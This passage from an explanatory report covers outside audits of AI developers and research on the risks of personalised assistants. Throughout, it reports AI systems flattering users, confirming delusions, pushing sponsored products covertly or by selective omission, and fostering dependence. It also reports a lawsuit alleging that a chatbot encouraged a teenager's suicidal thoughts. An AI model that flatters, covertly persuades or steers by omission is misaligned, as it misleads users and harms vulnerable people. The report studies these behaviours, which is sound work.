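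In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR disclosed the same terms when it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

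METR's account of its own behaviour is credible, partly because it volunteers the weakness. But readers can't tell whether they would have seen a damning report. Suppose a laboratory evaluates ten models and finds four dangerous, and the developers block three of those four reports. The public would see six good reports and one bad one, and every published word could be true. Because METR states the terms, readers can at least allow for this. A developer that says only that "outside experts" tested its model doesn't give readers the information to do so.

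An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism, even when no contract requires it to. A legal right to inspect would remove that pressure, provided the developer couldn't choose its own inspector.

### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the laws it builds on, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't require such audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from relying on developers' own reports to independent verification.

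LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the main duties. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially changed model. An independent third party must audit them every year, under rules about what the auditor can see and what the developer has to publish. According to Illinois Senate GOP (2026), developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

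The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins note that the audit requirement doesn't apply until 1 January 2028. Models may change a great deal before the first audit. Annual audits are also infrequent for products that developers can alter overnight. Auditors could partly make up for this by recording a fingerprint of each model they examined, so that others could check whether users were still getting that model.

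The Illinois Act requires developers to hire the auditor themselves, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). This gives auditors a reason not to upset companies that may hire them again. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and their audits are still useful, but investors can eventually check a company's accounts against whether it pays its debts. If an AI auditor overlooks a small chance of catastrophe, nothing may ever happen that reveals the mistake.

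Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. Because the Commission chooses the experts, they don't need to please the developer to get more work. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models since August 2026.

The Illinois audits also examine whether a developer complies with the law, which requires it to have a safety framework but lets it write that framework itself. A company could pass by following a weak framework. The framework concerns catastrophic risks, and MS Law Group point out that the Act isn't a typical AI law about bias or disclosures to consumers. A developer could therefore pass its audit in 2028 even if nobody had tested what its chatbot tells people about painkillers and blood-pressure tablets.

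## Risks of personalised assistants to the individual

An audit examines the model that every customer gets, but many assistants are now personalised, using stored or inferred information about each user to adapt their behaviour to that person. This information can make an answer more accurate or just more pleasing, and the user may not be able to tell which.

### How an assistant adapts to its user

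Companies usually personalise an assistant without changing the model. Their software keeps notes about the user as ordinary text and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. Suppose the woman with the painkiller mentioned her blood-pressure tablets to her chatbot last month. When she asks about ibuprofen today, four things might happen:

1. The software retrieves its notes on her, such as "takes blood-pressure tablets" and "dislikes long answers".
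2. It puts them in the prompt with the company's general instructions and her question.
3. The model writes an answer based on all of this text.
4. After the conversation, a model summarises what she said and adds it to the notes.

Users can write some of a personalised assistant's notes about them, as *custom instructions*. Karny and colleagues warn that even an innocent instruction to "be supportive" might produce a chatbot that never challenges harmful ideas. Other notes come from past chats or other services. Google's Gemini can use people's search history, and Meta's assistant can use their Facebook and Instagram activity, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025).

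A model can also infer things a user never said. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which models inferred personality traits from conversations of just 15 turns. Such inferences can be stereotypes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research in which models given an unusual combination of traits fell back on the views people stereotypically associate with those traits.

Training on user approval changes the model for everyone. The ratings are usually used to train a *preference model*, which predicts how much people will like a reply and scores the chatbot's attempts. The chatbot learns from these scores what pleases people in general, and the notes add what might please this user in particular.

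### The trust and disclosure loop

Personalisation could create a loop. The assistant's replies suit the user, so she feels understood and trusts it more. She then tells it more about herself, and its replies suit her even better. None of this requires its answers to become more accurate, so her trust could keep growing even if they became worse.

Personal details can still make a chatbot's answers more accurate. If a user asking about a drug mentions the tablets she already takes, the chatbot can warn her about an interaction it would otherwise miss. If she adds that her sister takes both drugs without trouble, that remark also makes the reply feel more personal, but it shows the chatbot what answer she hopes for and is almost no evidence that the drugs are safe for her.

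Researchers have measured some links in the loop better than others. The best evidence on feeling understood comes from a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). People felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed, especially if their chatbot was sycophantic (actively affirmed their views), even though the chatbots kept no memory between conversations.

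Experiments described below show that agreement raises trust. There is weaker support for the claim that trust leads to disclosure. It comes largely from theories of human friendship and from studies of people who use companion chatbots such as Replika, in which closeness and disclosure grew together. Confiding in a chatbot may make people feel close to it as much as feeling close makes them confide.

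Jain and colleagues measured part of the last step, in which an assistant uses what people disclose to fit its answers to them. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and then rate its explanations of political topics. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. The shift was between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale.

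In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's received neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice, but the effects differed between the summary and profile versions.

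This is evidence that memory does not quickly make people feel attached. But the researchers planned the sample size, 1,140 participants, to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed smaller ones. Five days is also a short period, since people use commercial assistants for months.

### Agreement and trust

People often take agreement as a sign that they are right, but it is weaker evidence when it comes from an assistant that leans towards their opinion. Suppose a man has a hunch about each of 100 yes-or-no questions, and 80 of his hunches are right. An independent assistant ignores his hunches and is right 90 per cent of the time, whether his hunch is right or wrong. An agreeable assistant repeats his hunch on a random half of the questions and answers the rest as the independent assistant would.

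| | Independent assistant | Agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 85 |
| Answers that agree with him | 74 | 87 |
| Share of those answers that are right | 97% | 87% |

An agreeable assistant confirms a user's opinions more often, but it makes more mistakes and its confirmation is weaker evidence that the user is right. Its mistakes are also harder for the user to catch, because most of them are mistakes the user has already made.

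Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how such agreement affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum's readers. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that approved or disapproved of what they had done.

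| Estimated effect of a sycophantic reply | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right (1 to 7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict (1 to 7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability (0 to 7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking it again (1 to 7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

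In the imagined disputes, people trusted the adviser that contradicted the forum's consensus more. If the forum was right, this extra trust was unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense, because it went to the worse adviser. Stated trust also did not predict influence. People said they trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but sycophancy affected their judgement just as much.

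The third experiment is harder to interpret, because nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. Cheng and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups may therefore come partly from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves. They acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

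Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, rather than a disapproving one, and found less effect on judgement. Over three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Neither result rules out an effect on willingness to apologise, but together they suggest that comparing sycophantic chatbots with disapproving ones exaggerates the harm of ordinary flattery.

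Cheng and colleagues' figures on how often chatbots flatter people also need care. They report that the 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. For general advice, this rate counts only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, which a typical model gave to 885 of 3,027 questions. On the Reddit disputes, models sided with the person in the wrong 51 per cent of the time. The preprint's method forced them to choose one of two verdicts, so choosing at random would have given about the same result. The models judged these disputes poorly, but the 51 per cent doesn't by itself show a bias towards the user.

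### Memory and sycophancy

Jain and colleagues also tested whether context about a user makes models more sycophantic. They gave five models ten disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's past chats, or with a memory profile built from those chats. The table shows how often the models did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong, and the change in percentage points with context.

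| | No context | Past chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profile contained less information than the chats but had a much larger effect on three of the models. Jain and colleagues point out that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have mattered more than the profile's contents. Some models became more agreeable even after unrelated, machine-written conversations, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

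*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that the details of a profile often matter little. The study tested models on the same questions with many different user profiles. Of the cases of sycophancy, 57.8 per cent occurred on questions where at least three-quarters of the profiles produced it, and only 5.5 per cent were specific to a few profiles. Models may therefore flatter almost any user whose profile they are given, though on some of these questions they might have done so without a profile.

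*PersistBench* (2026) checked this by removing the memories. Sycophancy fell substantially in all five models it tested this way, but the average failure rate was still about 30 per cent. That figure may be an overestimate, because the model that judged the replies still had access to the memories and might have counted accidental agreement as flattery.

The content of an assistant's memory may affect sycophancy more than the amount it remembers. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a study by Prasad, not yet peer-reviewed, that ran 80,433 trials on six models. In those trials, sycophancy depended much more on whether the earlier conversation leaned towards agreement or correction than on its length. If this holds for stored memories, remembering times when it corrected the user could make an assistant less agreeable.

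*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gave nine models random descriptions of users. The descriptions made the models more emotionally aligned with the user, but their effect on independence of judgement depended on the model's role. A sympathetic reply therefore does not always defer to the user on the facts.

### Warmth and training on approval

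Many companies want their assistants to sound warm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that the error rates of five models rose by 10 to 30 percentage points after they were trained to give warmer replies. The warm models gave worse medical advice and promoted conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad.

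Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute these declines to the training material. Models trained on emotional conversations may do badly on factual tests because the tests are unlike their training. They found that even training in a neutral tone made models less reliable, while training that combined relevant tasks with a suitable tone improved both empathy and reliability.

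If Shi and colleagues are right, companies can make models warm without making them less accurate. But their finding that neutral training also causes errors doesn't rule out that warmth contributes to them. Researchers could measure its effect by training two copies of a model on the same factual content, one in a warm tone and one in a neutral tone, and comparing their error rates. Whether or not warmth itself causes errors, training a model mainly on comforting conversations will probably make it less reliable.

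In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in its trials had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had released it anyway.

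Trials by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest why this version did well with users. When 500 people briefly tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. In another of their experiments, people rated a sycophantic chatbot no higher than a neutral one for practical advice and new perspectives.

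### Dependence and loneliness

In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as understood by it as by the people in their lives. The average gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but spent about as much time with other people.

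The difference in satisfaction is small, and a comparison with a neutral chatbot doesn't show whether people would have been better off without any chatbot. It is still a reason for concern, because people who enjoy their friends' company less might eventually see them less often. The trial was too short to show whether this happens.

In a 2025 trial on chatbots and loneliness, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier overall.

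Trials like these include few people in crisis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two Anthropic employees, used Claude models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. In 0.076 per cent of the conversations, the potential for distorted beliefs was severe, for example because Claude confirmed a user's conviction that others were conspiring against them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

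The rate is uncertain. The classifier came within one level of human ratings in more than 95 per cent of test cases, but there were only four levels, so calling a "moderate" case "severe" would count as a success. Because severe cases are so rare, such mistakes could greatly change the rate. These figures also describe *potential* harm. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken actions that didn't reflect their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Others may have had regrets without telling Claude.

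The risk was highest when people asked about their own lives. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with about 5 per cent on health and wellness and fewer than 1 per cent on software development. In conversations showing marked dependence, about one user in four appeared to have no functioning human support. These users may have nobody else to turn to, which makes it harder to say whether their dependence does more harm than good.

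In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received a lower share. Ratings can thus reveal mistakes that users have noticed while rewarding those they have missed. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On questions designed to invite these harms, selecting replies that the model scored highly did not make harmful replies much more or less common.

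Some families blame chatbots for deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. Even if a court upheld such a claim, the case wouldn't show how often chatbots contribute to self-harm or lead someone to seek help. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, so a popular assistant will talk to many people in danger every day.

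### Where personalisation helps

The strongest case for personalisation is that the right answer often depends on who is asking. A painkiller that is safe for one person can be dangerous for another, and an explanation of fractions that suits a ten-year-old will not suit an accountant. Someone who has to repeat her medical history in every conversation will sometimes forget part of it. Akbulut and colleagues also cite wider access to technology and the difficulty of serving people with different values through one standard assistant.

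Much of the evidence for the benefits of personalisation concerns what people like or do, and provides little information about accuracy. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which people preferred replies from models trained on users' preferences to unpersonalised replies. They also cite earlier research in which messages matched to people's personalities were more persuasive, including messages about health. Such matching would help persuade someone to take up exercise, but the same research found that it also worked in advertising.

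The experiments on memory and sycophancy are poorly suited to detecting the benefits of personalisation. In the disputes that Jain and colleagues used, the student's past chats had no bearing on who was in the wrong, so memory could hardly improve the verdict. In a fairer test, half the questions could depend on a stored fact, such as whether the user takes blood-pressure tablets, and the other half could test whether the model repeats a stored opinion. Researchers could then count the mistakes that memory prevents as well as those it causes.

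An assistant can be most valuable to people who can't check what it tells them. In 2023 Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing a tool that uses GPT-4 to describe photographs. By September, 16,000 blind and partially sighted testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI. A blind person can use such a tool to choose a shirt at midnight without waiting for help, or to read a private letter without showing it to a stranger.

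A blind user can't glance at a letter to check an AI tool's description of it. Suppose the tool misreads 2 per cent of letters. A sighted user who glances at the page might catch nine in ten of these mistakes and be misled by one letter in 500. A blind user who catches none would be misled by one in 50, ten times as many, though he may also gain much more from the tool. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on its tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street.

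Blind people don't necessarily allow for this risk when they use descriptions. In a 2017 study of automatic captions on social media, Haley MacLeod and colleagues found that blind people placed great trust in the captions. When a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, they tended to invent details to explain the mismatch. They were more likely to suspect the caption when its wording emphasised that it might be wrong. A user checking a medicine bottle could photograph it again from another angle or try another app, though two apps may share the same fault. For anything dangerous, the user still needs help from a sighted person or a label designed for blind people.

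### What memory and account access expose

A personalised assistant needs information that could harm its user if the wrong people obtained it. Over a year, a user's questions can reveal an illness, a debt and a failing marriage, even if a single question about a painkiller reveals little. A memory summary condenses these details into a few lines that are easier to search, copy or leak than the original conversations. The summary can also preserve mistakes, for instance if a user asks about a drug for her mother and the software records that the user takes it.

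The option to delete information helps only if people use it and the company can carry out their requests. Jain and colleagues let their 38 students remove any exchange from the study, and six students removed a total of 14 out of roughly 3,400. The students may have had little to hide, or may have avoided sensitive subjects from the start, but regular users of a commercial assistant are unlikely to review their histories more carefully. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. The order applied for a time, regardless of OpenAI's usual deletion policy.

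It would be safer to store less, for example by recording the woman's medicines but not her remarks about her marriage. Some assistants let users hold conversations that aren't saved to memory. This works best for people who know beforehand that a conversation will become private, but many don't know.

The risk grows when an assistant can act in a user's accounts. An assistant that can send email or make payments may act on a mistake before the user sees it, whereas a mistake in an answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. Anyone who gained control of the assistant could also reach everything it can reach, so connecting it to her email, calendar and bank puts all three at risk together. Her inbox also contains messages from friends, who never agreed to let an assistant read them.

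A user can limit the damage an assistant might do by granting it only the access a task requires. An assistant that arranges meetings needs her calendar but not her bank account, and it can draft an invitation without permission to send it. The company that provides the assistant can also require her approval before any payment or deletion. But if the assistant asks for approval 50 times a day, she will probably start approving requests without reading them, especially if it has been right for months. Companies should therefore save these requests for actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, and let the assistant do things like move a draft to another folder without asking.

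## Risks of personalised assistants to society

A wrong answer mostly hurts the person who acts on it. Other harms appear only when millions of people use the same few assistants, because one company can then influence them all in the same direction or mislead them all at once. Researchers have produced several of these effects in experiments, but the largest feared harms, such as swinging an election, are still forecasts.

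### How much personal data adds to persuasion

Many people fear that an assistant with personal information about its users will find the argument that persuades each of them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms with GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81 per cent higher than for participants who debated a human without it.

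That comparison changes both the debater and the data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The article originally reported a significant difference between these two conditions, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.07).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 19 models tried to change people's minds on 707 political issues. Three ways of using personal data were tested, including training a model on it, and none moved opinions by more than one extra point on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to offer facts and evidence added over two points.

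The third study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. It did not test the use of personal data.

| | Participants persuaded or debated | Effect of personal data | Main comparison with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
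| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | 900 | Odds +49% (−3% to +128%) | Odds +81% for GPT-4 with personal data |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | Not tested | AI 4.6 points ahead of elite debaters |

In the 2025 experiment, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Personal data added 0.43 points, about a twentieth as much. The debate study doesn't contradict this, because its interval for the effect of personal data runs from a slight decrease in the odds to more than a doubling. Personal data may also have mattered more in that study because GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, which made the choice of argument more important.

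Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of its two studies but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a company with a mistaken profile could lose more than it gains by personalising.

This evidence does not show what an assistant could do with a year of someone's conversations. The 2025 team gave its models an opinion score, a written explanation of that opinion and, for some methods, nine facts about the person. A model can also adapt to what someone writes during a conversation, without a stored profile. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Tailoring may explain part of this difference, but a conversation also has room for more facts.

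The number of facts seems to matter most. In the 2026 experiments, AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to whether people felt their conversation partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If people can't tell which claims are false, a persuasive AI's honesty depends on whoever trains and instructs it.

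AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, a question that matters more for an assistant people use daily than for a single debate.

This is a risk to society because one supplier's influence doesn't cancel out. Canvassers from rival parties partly offset each other, but if most voters ask the same assistant about a tax, and its developer has decided which side it will argue for, it pushes them all towards that side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would concentrate power even if everyone had equal access to the assistant. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange texts with voters, but both effects on power are forecasts.

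### When everyone makes the same mistake

An assistant can also harm a population without trying to persuade anyone. Suppose 1,000 people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about drugs and get 5 per cent wrong. They might make their errors independently, or all follow one assistant with the same error rate.

| | Independent errors | One shared assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people wrong per question | 50 | 50 |
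| Number wrong on a particular question | Usually 36 to 64 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Questions that the majority gets wrong | Practically none | About 5 |

The average number of errors is the same, but the shared assistant produces 1,000 errors on each of five questions and none on the other 95. Asking a neighbour doesn't help with those five, because the neighbour used the same assistant. Errors concentrated in this way can also overwhelm services, such as a hospital that can treat 50 poisonings but not 1,000 at once.

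Shared errors can be easier to notice and correct, since 1,000 identical poisonings are hard to overlook and a single correction can prevent the next 1,000. The assistant may also be more accurate than the people it replaces. If 1,000 people answering independently would make about 50 errors on every question, an assistant that was wrong only 1 per cent of the time would reduce the average to 10. But those errors would all fall on one question in 100, on which all 1,000 people would be wrong at once. The assistant would therefore do more harm overall only if 1,000 simultaneous errors were more than 100 times as harmful as 50.

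Errors don't need to match perfectly to cause this problem. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of n forecasters, then:

effective number of independent forecasters = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between AI agents running on the same model. Ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and by the same formula 1,000 would equal only about 1.5. A market of ten agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. That difference is within the margin of error, so the other nine agents do not appear to have improved accuracy.

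The correlated errors were observed in AI agents answering 50 questions, not in members of the public. People who consult an assistant also bring their own knowledge, which should make their errors less alike. The claim that a population would make the same mistake together is therefore still mostly a forecast.

When decision-makers share a tool, the same people can also be rejected everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this concern to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off once they all adopt it. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. A good applicant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all five if the employers err independently, but a 1 in 10 chance if they use the same tool.

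*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how alike AI models are depends partly on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 per cent of questions. But if neither model ever misses the easier half of the questions, each must miss 20 per cent of the harder half, and both will be wrong on 2 per cent of all questions by chance alone. An analyst who ignores difficulty will therefore find twice as many shared errors as expected, even though there is no excess agreement once difficulty is taken into account.

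This is a good reason to distrust headlines about models "thinking alike", but it matters less to someone who wants a second opinion. A second model that tends to fail on the same questions as the first gives her little protection against errors, whatever the cause.

### The same prose, different facts

Experiments on writing show a similar loss of variety. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories written with AI ideas were better on average, but those stories were also more alike. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the tool, even though this left readers of the whole collection with less variety.

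The way developers train a model may be one reason its users' writing becomes more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that people's essays became more similar when they wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with one that lacked this training. Training on approval teaches a model to favour the kind of text that most raters like, so we would expect it to produce a narrower range of text.

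Writing tools can narrow opinions too. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. A company whose assistant slightly favoured one side could have this effect on many writers without intending it.

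One worry about personalised assistants is that each user will receive a different account of the facts. Social media raised the same worry about "filter bubbles" and "echo chambers", but Akbulut and colleagues note that evidence on personalised language models is still scarce. The best evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who found that a chatbot's explanations of politics moved towards students' views once it could infer them. The study was small and did not show that the students' views ended up further apart.

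Personalised assistants could give people different accounts of the same evidence. For example, two neighbours who disagree about rent control might ask the same assistant what the research shows. One answer might begin with tenants who kept their homes and the other with landlords who stopped building, both in the same calm tone. Both answers may be entirely true, but neither neighbour sees what the other was told, whereas a newspaper's critics can all read the same article. Researchers could test for this by sending the same question from many user profiles and comparing which facts each answer leaves out.

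### Advertising and divided loyalty

A company that earns money from advertisers as well as users may be tempted to serve the advertisers at the users' expense. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far this could go. They secretly marked a random fifth of the e-books in a large catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book from the catalogue.

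| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

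Telling the chatbot to persuade greatly increased its success, while the chat format alone made little difference. Labels and a warning reduced that success by less than six points, which could be chance. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but it still worked much better than a prominent place in the list.

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The score understates how many people saw the labels, since someone can read "Sponsored" without concluding that the chatbot is biased. But without labels, only 22 per cent of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

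The experiment doesn't show that people got worse books. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were as good as the others on average, and people in every condition were about equally willing to keep their book rather than take a dollar. After learning about the persuasion, about 5% changed their minds and took the dollar. However, a real sponsor might pay most to promote products people wouldn't otherwise buy. ProMarket describes another experiment in which people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products.

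Other research also finds that people miss such advertising. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a test in which 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot that had no ads, hidden ads or labelled ads. *LLMAdBench* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which users often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies with undisclosed ads. User ratings would therefore be a poor safeguard here too.

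Advertising in chatbots is already widespread, but in a milder form. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by October 2026 ChatGPT carried ads in 89 countries, for users of its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI promises to label ads and keep them from influencing answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, the company also said when it announced its first tests that ads would not appear beside conversations about health, so the woman with the painkiller shouldn't see one beside her answer.

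A user can't check from her own conversations whether ads influence the answers. An outsider could get some evidence by asking the same shopping questions many times before and after a brand starts advertising. Such checks will matter more if ads move closer to the conversation. OpenAI has begun testing agents sponsored by businesses, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to let businesses reach consumers "in more native ways". Labelled ads already exist, but covert steering by a major assistant is so far a forecast based on experiments.

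The conflict of interest is sharper when an assistant buys things for its user. Suppose a $30 kettle and a $40 kettle would suit her equally well, but the assistant's operator earns $1 on the cheaper one and $4 on the other. The assistant can steer her to the $40 kettle without lying, by mentioning the cheaper kettle's one bad review and leaving out the other's. If it places the order itself, she may never see the cheaper kettle.

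Users who suspect that an assistant favours sponsored products have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a request of about thirty tokens to the question removed this bias in all 12 models it tested. According to the paper, the defence doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products. It also doesn't help the many people who never suspect a bias, or anyone who lets the assistant handle the whole purchase.

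### Rules for companion and human-like assistants

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on assistants that act like friends. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar reminder every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Both laws require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and California's lets people sue if a violation injures them.

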